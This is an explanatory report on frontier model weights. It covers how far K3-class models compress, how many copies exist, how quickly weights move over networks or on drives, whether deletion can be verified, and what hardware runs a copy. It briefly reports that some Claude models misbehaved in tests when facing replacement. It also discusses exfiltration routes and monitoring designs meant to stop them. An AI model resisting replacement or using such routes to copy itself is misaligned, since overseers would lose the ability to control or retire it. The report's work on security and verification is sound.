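The best recent result at about 2 bits is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026). It describes a mixture-of-experts model with 74 billion parameters, or 148 gigabytes at 16 bits. NVIDIA reduced the experts to 2.06 bits per parameter and kept the other parts at 4 bits or more, which shrank the model to 22.1 gigabytes. It then trained the compressed model on 26 billion tokens to reproduce the 16-bit version's probabilities for each next token.

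This worked well for skills. The model lost about 3% of its score on GPQA and about 5% on a test of terminal tasks, but it lost 22% on recall of facts. The difference makes sense because more training can restore a general skill, but 26 billion tokens will include only some of the obscure facts that rounding erased.

NVIDIA calls this degree of quantization "lossy by design". NVIDIA wanted the best model that fits into 24 gigabytes, and found that a larger model at 2 bits beats a smaller one at higher precision. For a backup, the relevant comparison is between the 2-bit copy and the original, and the copy is clearly worse on rare facts.

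In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) went further, compressing Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter. They then trained it on 1 billion tokens to recover performance, and it lost only 1.6% on MMLU. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file must have kept much of the model's knowledge.

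The same work suggests that Llama-3-70B could be compressed to 0.1 bits per parameter, but Brown and colleagues based this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and didn't test the compressed model on any task. The 1.15-bit result also calls for caution, because Qwen2-1.5B has about one two-thousandth as many parameters as K3 and doesn't use experts. In addition, MMLU tests well-known facts more than obscure ones, and Bolt's results suggest that compressed models lose obscure facts first.

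### More training data, more damage from rounding

Models may become harder to compress as developers train them on more data. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, rounded their weights to fewer bits, and fitted a formula for how much worse the models became. The damage shrinks exponentially as the number of bits increases, and it grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. Intuitively, a model trained on more data makes fuller use of each parameter, so it needs more of that parameter's precision. The formula implies that, past a certain point, extra training data makes the rounded model worse.

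AMD's observation about size fits this pattern, because with a given amount of data a larger model has fewer training tokens per parameter. The formula also suggests that results for older models such as Mixtral may not hold for newer ones that have had more training. But the largest model in the study had 1.7 billion parameters, so applying the formula to K3 is a big extrapolation. The part about rounding after training doesn't describe K3's 4-bit weights, because K3 was trained with the rounding in place, but it would apply to rounding the published files further.

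### How much knowledge fits in a parameter

Another argument for a minimum size comes from information theory. Li, who estimated the sizes of closed models by testing them on obscure facts, cites two measurements of how much information a parameter can hold. Allen-Zhu and a different Li trained models on invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

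These are the same bits that make up a file. Picking out one year from a span of 500 takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs four or five parameters to store the year a university was founded.

If K3 stored as much knowledge as these figures allow, its 2.8 trillion parameters would contain 5.6 to 10 trillion bits, or 0.7 to 1.26 TB, and no smaller file could hold all of it. K3's published files are only 1.2 to 2.2 times that size.

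Better training doesn't seem to raise the limit, since Li found no clear gain over time in how many facts models of a given size store. By one estimate, models' ability per parameter on standard benchmarks doubles every three and a half months. Li calculates that if recall of rare facts had improved as fast, scores on his test would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month, ten times what he measured.

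The argument applies less to reasoning, which doesn't depend on storing each answer separately. According to the work that Li discusses, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. A compressed model that has lost obscure facts might still write good software, and it could look up some of those facts with a search engine. The capacity figures also describe how much a model can store under ideal training. Nobody knows how much of its capacity K3 uses, and if it uses only half, a smaller file could preserve everything it has stored.

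Even so, the argument makes the 0.1-bit claim hard to believe for factual knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, Llama-3-70B could hold 17.5 gigabytes of facts, while a file at 0.1 bits per parameter would be less than 0.9 gigabytes. Most of the facts would be lost unless the model uses only a twentieth of its capacity.

### Pruning and distillation

Some large reductions come from removing parameters rather than storing them in fewer bits. Pruning deletes the parts of a network that contribute least. Pruning and distillation can both produce a very good small model, but it is a different model from the original.

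Bolt mixes these savings together. NVIDIA made it from a model with 120 billion parameters, using an automated search that kept between 240 and 496 of the original 512 experts in each layer and narrowed many of those it kept. The pruned model also uses 9 experts per token instead of 22. NVIDIA then trained it on 120 billion tokens to imitate the original model, which took 128 GPUs about 64 hours. The average score on nine benchmarks fell from 57.6 to 54.7, measured before some further training and any quantization.

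The parent would take up 240 gigabytes at 16 bits, so Bolt is about 11 times smaller. Pruning shrank the model by a factor of 1.6, and quantization shrank it by a further factor of 6.7. Recall of facts fell from 26.0 in the parent to 21.8 after pruning and 16.9 after quantization.

### How much smaller K3 could get

Most headline compression ratios start from 16 bits. K3 starts from 4, so it has already had most of the benefit.

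QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* goes further, storing the experts at an average of 2.5 bits, with 3 bits in roughly the first third of the layers and 2 bits in nearly all the others. The files total about 0.97 TB. The conversion took under 40 minutes on eight GPUs and involved no retraining. QuantTrio confirmed that the model loads and generates text, but published no benchmark scores. It also measured how far the weights had moved from the originals, on a scale where 0 is a perfect copy. The result was about 0.18 for the 3-bit layers and 0.45 for the 2-bit ones. Other models have become much worse at this precision without retraining, so this version of K3 is probably worse than the original.

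| Version of K3 | File size | What is known about quality |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | No public version |
| Published files | 1.56 TB | The finished model |
| Published files with lossless compression | about 1.42 TB | Identical |
| Experts at 2.5 bits (QuantTrio) | 0.97 TB | Loads and runs, no benchmarks |
| Experts at 2.06 bits, as in Bolt | about 0.81 TB | Untested on K3, and Bolt lost facts even after retraining |
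| All parameters at 1.15 bits (Brown and colleagues) | about 0.40 TB | Tested only on a model with 1.5 billion parameters |

At Bolt's precision, K3 would be about 7 times smaller than at 16 bits, but only about half the size of the published files. The 1.15-bit version would be about 14 times smaller than the 16-bit version and about 4 times smaller than the published files. Producing the versions in the last two rows would also require retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Retraining means holding the equivalent of a full checkpoint, 28 to 39 TB, in memory, which takes a large training cluster.

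Even the most extreme compression saves little more than a terabyte of disk space for a backup, which is a poor reason to accept a worse model. The savings matter more to someone trying to run K3, because accelerator memory is far scarcer than disk space.

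## How many copies of a model exist, and can anyone confirm that all are gone?

Copying a frontier model takes minutes or hours, even without further compression. K3's published files total about 1.56 terabytes, or 12.5 trillion bits. A fast home connection, which carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, can transfer them in about three and a half hours. Companies and datacenters have faster links.

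| | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3's published files (1.56 TB) | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Full checkpoint of a model that size, low estimate (28 TB) | 2.6 days | 6.2 hours | 37 minutes |
| Full checkpoint, high estimate (39 TB) | 3.6 days | 8.7 hours | 52 minutes |

These times assume that the link runs at full speed and carries nothing else. At half the speed, they double.

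A portable 2-terabyte drive also holds K3, with space left over. Such a drive costs roughly $100 to a few hundred dollars, depending on whether it is a spinning disk or a solid-state drive. For the largest files, transporting drives by car can be faster than sending the data over a network. A courier who carries 39 TB of drives to a site an hour away moves data as fast as a link of 87 gigabits per second, not counting the time it takes to fill the drives.

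### By courier to Los Alamos

OpenAI delivered a frontier model by hand in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that the company agreed that January to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers at two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model.

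Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network. OpenAI confirms that it has deployed reasoning models there. Neither mentions the briefcases, so that detail comes only from Vox.

This copy is unusually hard to destroy by accident. The laboratory's computers aren't connected to the wider internet, so a bad command or a hacker in OpenAI's own systems can't reach it. The copy is also stored alongside the hardware to run it, Venado's 2,560 chips, each of which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. o3 could therefore keep running at Los Alamos even if OpenAI lost every commercial datacenter it uses. The isolation also prevents OpenAI from deleting the copy remotely, and o3 can't be replaced with a newer model until somebody brings one to the laboratory.

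### Where copies pile up

According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, the 2024 RAND report on protecting weights identifies at least five settings in which a lab has to guard them: training, research, use inside the company, service to the public over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. Los Alamos is one such customer. Serving the public produces the most copies. According to *CloakLM* (2026), operators replicate finished models across accelerators, often in other companies' datacenters, and keep them in memory for long periods.

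Suppose a company serves a model of K3's size from five regions, with 20 groups of accelerators in each. Each group needs the whole model in memory, which makes 100 copies. If each group also keeps the files on local disks to restart quickly, there are another 100. Each region will probably have a master copy in object storage, a cloud service that spreads every file over many disks, usually in more than one building. The training team also has its checkpoints, and researchers may have experimental versions with slightly different weights.

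The company has more than 200 copies of the model, but the model's survival depends on how many separate sites have the files on disk. Copies in accelerator memory vanish when the power goes off, and a single fire could destroy all 20 groups in a building along with their disks. The company has the files on disk at five sites. If each site had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, the chance of losing all five that year would be one in 10 billion.

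The chances are not really independent, though. A war can hit several sites in one region, and a mistaken deletion command can erase the copies at every site that the same administrators control. Five copies that share one set of passwords are much less safe than the calculation suggests, and a copy on a disconnected drive adds more protection than a sixth online copy.

In October 2023, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The two companies had large cloud operations between them, and by 2025 Los Alamos was a third holder. Anthropic serves its Claude models itself and also sells them through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which both have datacenters on several continents. None of these companies publishes a count of copies or a list of the buildings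 that hold them.

### What happens to retired models

When a company retires a model, it removes most of the copies to free accelerators for the next one. If it also deleted the files, it would destroy the stored model more thoroughly than most fires could.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". It will keep them "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Its reasons include that some users prefer old models, researchers can still learn from them, and some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. More speculatively, Anthropic adds that models might have interests of their own.

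Anthropic's promise doesn't cover models that never get past testing, and it ends if the company ceases to exist. Anthropic doesn't say whether it will save the optimizer's state, how many copies it will keep, or how far apart they will be, so a single copy in one building would satisfy the promise.

Anthropic's promise is also only to store the models, not to run them. The company calls preservation a "small and low-cost first step", while the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in line with their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model and others can request access, but the company isn't committing to do the same for every model.

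Other labs may well keep their old weights too, since storage is cheap, but they don't seem to have promised to. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote at the time that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

### Published, served and unreleased models

How many copies exist depends mostly on what the developer has done with the model.

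Once a developer has published a model, nobody knows how many copies exist. A website can count downloads of K3, but it can't track which copies people later deleted, passed to colleagues or left on old drives. Some copies, such as VESSL's and QuantTrio's conversions, are no longer the same file as the original. Destroying every datacenter Moonshot AI uses would not remove the copies that others have stored elsewhere.

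A closed model in wide commercial use has far fewer holders, but its owner still has copies in many places. To wipe it out, an attacker would have to reach all the serving regions, any offline archive, and customers like Los Alamos, without a full list of where the copies are. Losing one site would reduce the owner's capacity to run the model, but the owner would very likely still have a copy.

Only an unreleased model still in training could be lost with a single building. It has no customers yet, so it doesn't need to be anywhere else, and its developer has strong reasons to keep it secret. The full checkpoint is also large and constantly changing, which makes it more work to copy off-site.

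Sending checkpoints to a second site is still fairly easy for a company that can afford the training run. Suppose the developer starts sending a 28 TB checkpoint every 24 hours over a 10-gigabit link, and each transfer takes 6.2 hours. In the worst case, the first site is lost just before a transfer finishes, and the newest complete copy is the one the developer started sending the day before. The developer then loses 24 + 6.2 hours, or about 30 hours of training, which is a bit over 1% of a three-month run. With a 100-gigabit link and a transfer every six hours, the loss would be under seven hours.

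A developer that makes no off-site copies would lose the entire training run if the datacenter were destroyed. Labs don't disclose whether they make such copies. Most probably do, given the cost of a frontier run, but organizations don't always back up important data. A fire at a South Korean government datacenter in 2025 destroyed files that had no copy elsewhere.

### Secrecy against survival

A backup protects a model from fire and war, but it also adds a place where someone could steal it. Most published security advice is about theft. RAND advises labs to hold their weights in a small number of closely controlled systems. It also recommends encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypting them only inside a heavily protected part of the processor, according to SecurityWeek's summary.

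RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further, describing sites meant to protect finished models from the most capable governments. These sites would have limited outside connections, fixed software, restricted physical access and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them awkward for general use. If the design works, even an owner who has lost all other copies could not easily get the weights out to restore the model.

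A lab that concentrates its weights at fewer sites gives up very little protection against accidents. With two sites and the same 1% chance for each, the risk of losing both in a year is one in 10,000, which is far higher than with five sites but still small. Concentration matters more in a deliberate attack, because the attacker has to find two targets instead of five or more. A lab that strictly follows the anti-theft advice and keeps its only copies in two well-known buildings is easier to sabotage.

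Encryption adds another way to lose a model. If the only machines that hold the key burn down, encrypted backups in other cities are useless, however many there are. The usual key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Data owners sometimes destroy a key on purpose to erase a large encrypted archive quickly.

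But encryption also eases the tension. Somebody who steals an encrypted copy can't use it without the key, so the owner can keep many encrypted copies in many places. Only the 32-byte key needs close protection, and the owner can split it among several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The owner picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each of three people one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

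Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, but the principle is the same. With the three shares in three cities, the key survives the loss of any one city, and a single corrupt employee can't steal it. This protects the copies in storage, but the copies that serve customers are still vulnerable because the machine has to decrypt the weights to use them.

Outsiders can see only part of what labs do in practice. The armed guard at Los Alamos suggests that OpenAI takes theft seriously, as does its 2023 statement that it gave outsiders access to its best models only through its own service, to keep the weights under its control. Thiergart expected labs to cut back on stray copies, but the need to serve more customers in more places pushes them to make more copies. For models on sale, that need seems to have had by far the larger effect. For models that are still secret,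 the only pressure on a lab to spread copies around is its own fear of losing them.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has several times ordered a company to destroy a model as a penalty for misusing personal data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel trace the practice to 2019, when the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms it had derived from people's information without proper notice and consent.

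The best-documented case is Everalbum, a photo app company that had used customers' pictures to improve its facial recognition. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete all models and algorithms it had developed, even in part, with the illegally collected data. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, told the FTC in a compliance report that it had done so. Mintz concludes that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms.

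That is probably true, but the evidence is a statement from the company that had to do the deletion. The statement is somewhat credible because the FTC can punish a company for lying to it, and a former employee might expose a hidden copy. But it doesn't rule out a forgotten backup, let alone a copy that somebody took home.

A 2022 FTC settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to pay a $1.5 million penalty and delete models built on children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) says the remedy might become standard even in cases that aren't really about algorithms. The FTC's order in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, also required deletion.

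EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* explains that these orders are meant to stop a business from continuing to profit from models it built improperly. Weak verification is tolerable for that purpose, because a company can hardly make money from a facial recognition product that it has sworn doesn't exist. But a single secret copy is enough to defeat an effort to keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands or to deprive a rival state of one.

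### Proving that one drive is empty

An inspector can get evidence that a particular device has erased its memory without taking the owner's word for it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) studies protocols for doing this, called proofs of secure erasure.

In a simple version, the inspector fills the device with random data. Suppose a 2 TB drive holds K3. The inspector sends it 2 TB of random data, which nobody can compress, and then asks for pieces from randomly chosen positions. A drive that stored all the random data has no room left for the model. If the owner secretly kept the 1.56 TB of weights, only 0.44 TB of the random data fits, or 22%. The chance that the drive holds any one requested piece would then be 22%, and the chance that it holds ten in a row would be 0.22¹⁰, or less than one in 3 million.

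The owner could cheat by putting the rest of the random data on a second device and fetching pieces as needed. Most earlier protocols dealt with this by assuming that the device being tested was cut off from all outside help. Bursuc and colleagues show that it's enough for communication with the second device to be relatively slow, because the inspector can then tell from a late answer that the device had to fetch the data.

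This is good evidence about one drive at one time, but it can't show whether the owner copied the model to another drive the week before. Making that copy takes 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit link.

### Proving that no copy remains

Inspectors can prove that a model still exists by finding one copy, but to prove that it is gone, they need to account for every place it could ever have been. Suppose they know of 20 places that held the model, and are 99% sure of each that the owner erased the files and that nobody had copied them first. If these judgments are independent, the inspectors can be only 82% sure (0.99²⁰) about all 20 together. With 100 places, the figure is 37%. Both figures leave out any places the inspectors don't know about.

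Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as a copy. The obvious way to search a computer for a known file is by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, so a search for the hashes of K3's official files would miss both VESSL's and QuantTrio's versions. It would also miss compressed or encrypted copies.

Old checkpoints are another problem, because a company that deletes its finished model but keeps a checkpoint from the last week of training can soon produce something almost as good. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with removing particular examples from a model's training data. Its method can drop the examples from one data store, but the paper warns that this doesn't establish that they have been erased from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies. The final weights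 also don't prove that the model never processed the data.

Proposals for international agreements on AI therefore mostly try to keep track of weights from the start, instead of searching for copies later. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that monitoring every copy of a model in use would be difficult, because inspectors would need to know every place where it runs. The approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a datacenter, and then to monitor that datacenter closely.

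They also suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, so that text gets through but training updates don't. The limit is meant to stop distant sites from training a model together, but it would also help here by slowing the removal of weights. At 1 megabit per second, K3's files would take 144 days to transfer, while the same connection could carry some 30,000 tokens of text every second. The owner could still make backups under supervision, but not in secret over the network.

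A newer paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), proposes tapping every cable that carries information between a datacenter and the outside world. The taps calculate and record hashes of the traffic as it passes. An auditor can later pick some of these hashes and demand the original data, which goes to a special facility that checks it without revealing it to the other side. If the owner supplies false data, the hashes won't match. Another device at the boundary removes any messages hidden in the timing of signals or in unused parts of the network traffic.

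The device is still a plan, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would monitor only the cables. The o3 weights reached Los Alamos in briefcases, and drives can leave a building the same way, so inspectors would also need guards, cameras and searches at the doors. All of this has to be in place before the first copy gets out. It could work for a future model that inspectors have followed since training began. It is years too late for K3, and probably too late for a closed model that has spent months in other companies' datacenters.

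The most detailed draft treaty does not depend on deleting models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², but would let people keep using existing models. To enforce the limits on training, governments would locate the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside monitored sites.

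Scher and colleagues argue that tracking AI chips is practical because the chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them. But a copy of a model can fit on a single 2-terabyte drive, which is inexpensive, draws no power in a drawer, and looks like any other drive. Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of finding the machines needed to use the model at large scale than of finding the drive.

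## What hardware does it take to run a copy?

Someone who has K3's files on a drive still needs machines that can run them, and those machines face two limits. The weights have to fit in fast memory. The processors also have to read the active parameters from that memory again for every new token, which sets a maximum speed for a single user:

Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

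Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processors can read from memory each second.

### What K3 reads for each token

Each token K3 generates requires reading about 137 GB of parameters. Only the selectable experts are in 4-bit form, which takes 4.25 bits per parameter, and those selected for one token take up 26 GB. The other 55.4 billion active parameters are stored at 16 bits each and take up 111 GB. If all 104 billion active parameters took 4.25 bits each, the total would be about 55 GB.

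The parts outside the selectable experts are about 2% of the model, but they account for four-fifths of the data read per token. Compressing the experts further therefore does little for a single user's speed. At QuantTrio's 2.5 bits per parameter, running K3 would still require reading about 126 GB per token.

| Hardware | Memory bandwidth | Maximum speed at 55 GB per token | Maximum speed at 137 GB per token |
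|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Nvidia B300 GPUs | 64 TB per second | 1,160 tokens per second | 470 tokens per second |
| Workstation | 0.8 TB per second | 15 tokens per second | 6 tokens per second |
| Fast solid-state drive | 0.014 TB per second | one token every 4 seconds | one token every 10 seconds |

K3 doesn't fit in the workstation's memory, although the workstation figures assume it does. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio, for example, had about the bandwidth used in those figures and came with up to 512 GB of memory for around $10,000. Four of them together could hold K3. If each ran a quarter of the layers in turn, the limit would still be 6 tokens per second, because only one machine would be reading from memory at a time. Splitting every layer across all four would raise the limit to 23 tokens per second, but the machines would then have to exchange results many times for each token.

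Somebody with only an ordinary computer and a solid-state drive could keep in memory the 111 GB that every token needs and read only the experts from the drive. That would take just under 2 seconds per token, or about 20 minutes for a 600-token answer. But K3 always reasons before it answers, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than 10 hours.

K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, so it needs about the same hardware if its weights have the same precision. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes one change that helps with long texts. In 24 of the 93 layers, K3 uses all the earlier text to process each new token, while K3.1 Pro selects at most 2,048 earlier positions.

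### Why real speeds are lower

Measured speeds on eight GPUs are about a quarter of the 470 tokens per second in the table. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026) reports 111 tokens per second for one user with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (LMSYS, 2026) reports about 113 with SGLang, a competing program. Both tests used GB300s, the version of the B300 that Nvidia builds into large racks.

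At 113 tokens per second, each token takes 8.8 milliseconds, of which reading the weights should take only about 2.1. The rest goes mostly to starting programs and waiting. Every token passes through 93 attention layers and 92 layers of experts, and the GPUs initially had to launch hundreds of tiny programs to produce it. Each layer is spread over eight GPUs, which also have to stop repeatedly to combine their results. LMSYS raised the speed from 44 tokens per second to 113 on the same kind of hardware by rewriting the software. The biggest group of gains, 28 tokens per second, came from faster communication between GPUs.

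Adding GPUs helps a single user very little. In vLLM, going from 8 to 16 GPUs doubled the bandwidth but only raised the speed from 111 to 118 tokens per second.

Networks can make the delays much worse. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated K3 on 192 combinations of network and software settings. On average, communication took 89% of the time. The slowest combination took nearly 16 times as long as the fastest, so the average is probably a poor estimate for a well-tuned server.

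Older chips such as Nvidia's H200 also have to convert K3's 4-bit weights before using them, because they can't calculate with them directly. On Moonshot AI's download page for K3, a user reports that 16 H200s produced only 16.8 tokens per second for one request, even though their combined bandwidth of about 77 TB per second is higher than that of eight B300s. The user blames the conversion for the low speed.

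Software can also partly get around the limit. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the shared weights can yield several tokens. This raised vLLM's speed on eight GPUs from 111 to 331 tokens per second. It works best on predictable text. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on coding and similar tasks, and about 2.6 on creative writing.

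### The smallest setups that work

The smallest documented setup for K3 is one server with eight B300s or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory, which leaves about 743 GB after loading the weights, according to the cloud company Spheron. Eight of the earlier B200s have 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little to hold the weights, so SGLang's Kimi K3 documentation lists a minimum of 16. It also lists minimums of 16 H200s, 32 H100s, or 32 of Huawei's Ascend A3 cards, so a copy can run without American chips.

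Most of the setups on that page are still awaiting final checks, but the H100 setup has some outside support. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s in July 2026, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. Together, the GPUs cost $64 an hour.

| Setup | Memory | Rough cost | Speed for one user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with a fast solid-state drive | 128 GB or more | a few thousand dollars | 0.5 at most |
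| Four Mac Studios | 2 TB | $40,000 | 6 to 23 at most |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 TB | $500,000 | 111–113 measured |
| 16 H200s | 2.3 TB | $48 an hour | 17 measured |
| 32 H100s | 2.6 TB | $64 an hour, or $1 million to buy | – |
| 64 B300s | 18.4 TB | $4 million | – |

The H200 price is based on the $3 per chip per hour that Erdil assumed in 2024. The H100 purchase price is based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The other purchase prices are rough estimates and could easily be off by half.

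Running a copy also requires suitable serving software. The user with the H200s first tried vLLM, but a fault in its early K3 version filled 130 GB of each chip's 141 GB, leaving too little memory to run the model. The weights should have needed only about 98 GB. SGLang ran K3 on the same machines. A backup of K3 should therefore include a working copy of the serving software.

### Why Moonshot recommends 64 or more

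Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, at least eight times the minimum, because the company says larger groups with fast connections use the hardware more efficiently. Most of the benefit comes from batching, in which the server produces the next token for many users at once, so the GPUs can read each weight once and use it for every user who needs it.

K3's experts make batching less effective for small numbers of users, because different users need different experts. The figures below show how much weight data must be read if every token picks 16 of the 896 experts in each layer at random.

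| Users served at once | Share of experts read | Total read | Read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 10 | 16% | 350 GB | 35 GB |
| 100 | 84% | 1,320 GB | 13 GB |
| 1,000 | nearly all | 1,560 GB | 1.6 GB |

With 1,000 users, each token requires about a ninetieth as much reading as with one user. But an eight-GPU server can't serve 1,000 users at once, because each conversation also needs working memory. SGLang's documentation for Kimi K3 puts the limit for one B300 server at about 100 simultaneous requests in the standard setup.

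A larger group of GPUs leaves much more memory for conversations because the GPUs can share one copy of the weights. Eight separate servers, each with its own copy, would have 8 × 743 GB, or 5.9 TB, left over. The same 64 GPUs sharing one copy would have 16.9 TB left. The gain is smaller in practice because some efficient layouts still put a full copy of the attention layers on every GPU. LMSYS puts these layers at about 72 GB per GPU.

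The user with 16 H200s measured the effect of batching on a small scale. One request produced 16.8 tokens per second, while 54 simultaneous requests produced 147 in total. The typical wait for an answer roughly doubled, from 28 to 60 seconds. At $48 an hour, the cost fell from about $790 to $91 per million tokens. Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch, so its own service must be far more efficient.

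Newer chips in larger groups do much better. LMSYS reports up to 2,633 tokens per second per GPU, while a single user on eight GPUs gets about 14 per GPU. These figures are not quite comparable, because the larger one seems to include prompt tokens, which take less time to process. A server can process a whole prompt in one pass, so its tokens share one reading of the weights, much as a batch of users does. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* explains that arithmetic limits how fast a server reads prompts, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes answers. If eight out of nine tokens were prompt tokens, as in one of vLLM's tests, each GPU would still write about 290 tokens per second, 20 times as many as for a single user.

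Operators have to choose between speed for each user and total output. In October 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reported that K3's paid service ran at 32.9 tokens per second, less than a third of what one user could get from a dedicated server. Moonshot AI also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that, according to Metro Libre, is two to three times as fast as the standard one and has the same capabilities.

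A small setup is enough for someone who only wants to use K3. The cloud company Runpod recommends a single B300 server for testing and for internal use by a few people at a time. Selling access to K3 at a competitive price takes more servers and enough customers to keep them busy.

### Running on ordinary processors

Ordinary server memory is slower than GPU memory but much cheaper, so an operator can use it to hold a very large model without a rack of the latest accelerators. KTransformers, a program for doing this, runs most of the model's experts on ordinary processors and the rest of the model on GPUs.

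Moonshot AI's deployment guide for Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, reports a test on two Intel server processors and eight Nvidia L20s, modest GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. The GPUs held 30 experts per layer. With 48 simultaneous requests, the machine processed 640 prompt tokens per second and generated 24.5. Those figures seem to be totals, in which case each request got about one token every two seconds. Such a machine probably costs tens of thousands of dollars.

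K3 would be slower on the same machine because it has nearly three times as many parameters in total and uses about three times as many per token. It would also need more than 1.5 TB of memory. A patient research team could still use a model like K3 on ordinary processors, but this setup couldn't replace a commercial service.

### How running capacity affects what a model can do

The same weights can give very different results on different amounts of hardware. Reasoning models such as K3 write long chains of thought before answering, and a tight length limit cuts them off before they finish. vLLM warns that a low test score for K3 is more often due to a cut-off answer than a wrong one.

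LMSYS' training test gives an idea of how much this matters. K3 was given the 30 competition math problems of AIME 2024, with each answer limited to 4,096 tokens, or about 6 cents of output at K3's launch price. It solved 13, or 43%. DeepSeek-V3-0324, an older and much weaker model, scored 57.9% on the same competition in the compression study discussed earlier, probably with a higher token limit.

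After 12 hours of further training under the same limit, K3 solved 23 of the 30 problems. It probably learned, in part, to finish sooner. Without such a tight limit, K3 scores 94.3% on MathVision, a different set of hard competition problems that include diagrams.

More hardware also allows more attempts. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of including at least one correct solution (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This helps most when someone can check the answers easily, for example by running a program's tests. It helps much less with a strategic judgment, because the user can't tell which of ten plausible answers is right. The 89% figure is also optimistic because it assumes the attempts are independent, and a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it every time.

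Many agents can also split a large job. Agents are copies of a model that use tools to work on tasks with little supervision. Kimi describes an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events in which K3 ran more than 20 agents at once. In another demonstration, K3 worked for 48 hours without help to design a small chip.

Slow hardware can make this kind of work impractical. K3 wrote 5.7 million tokens for the chip design if it was writing the whole time at its paid service's speed of 32.9 tokens per second. A workstation running at 6 tokens per second would take 11 days to write that many. A computer that read the experts from a solid-state drive would take about four months, with no way to tell until then whether the design worked.

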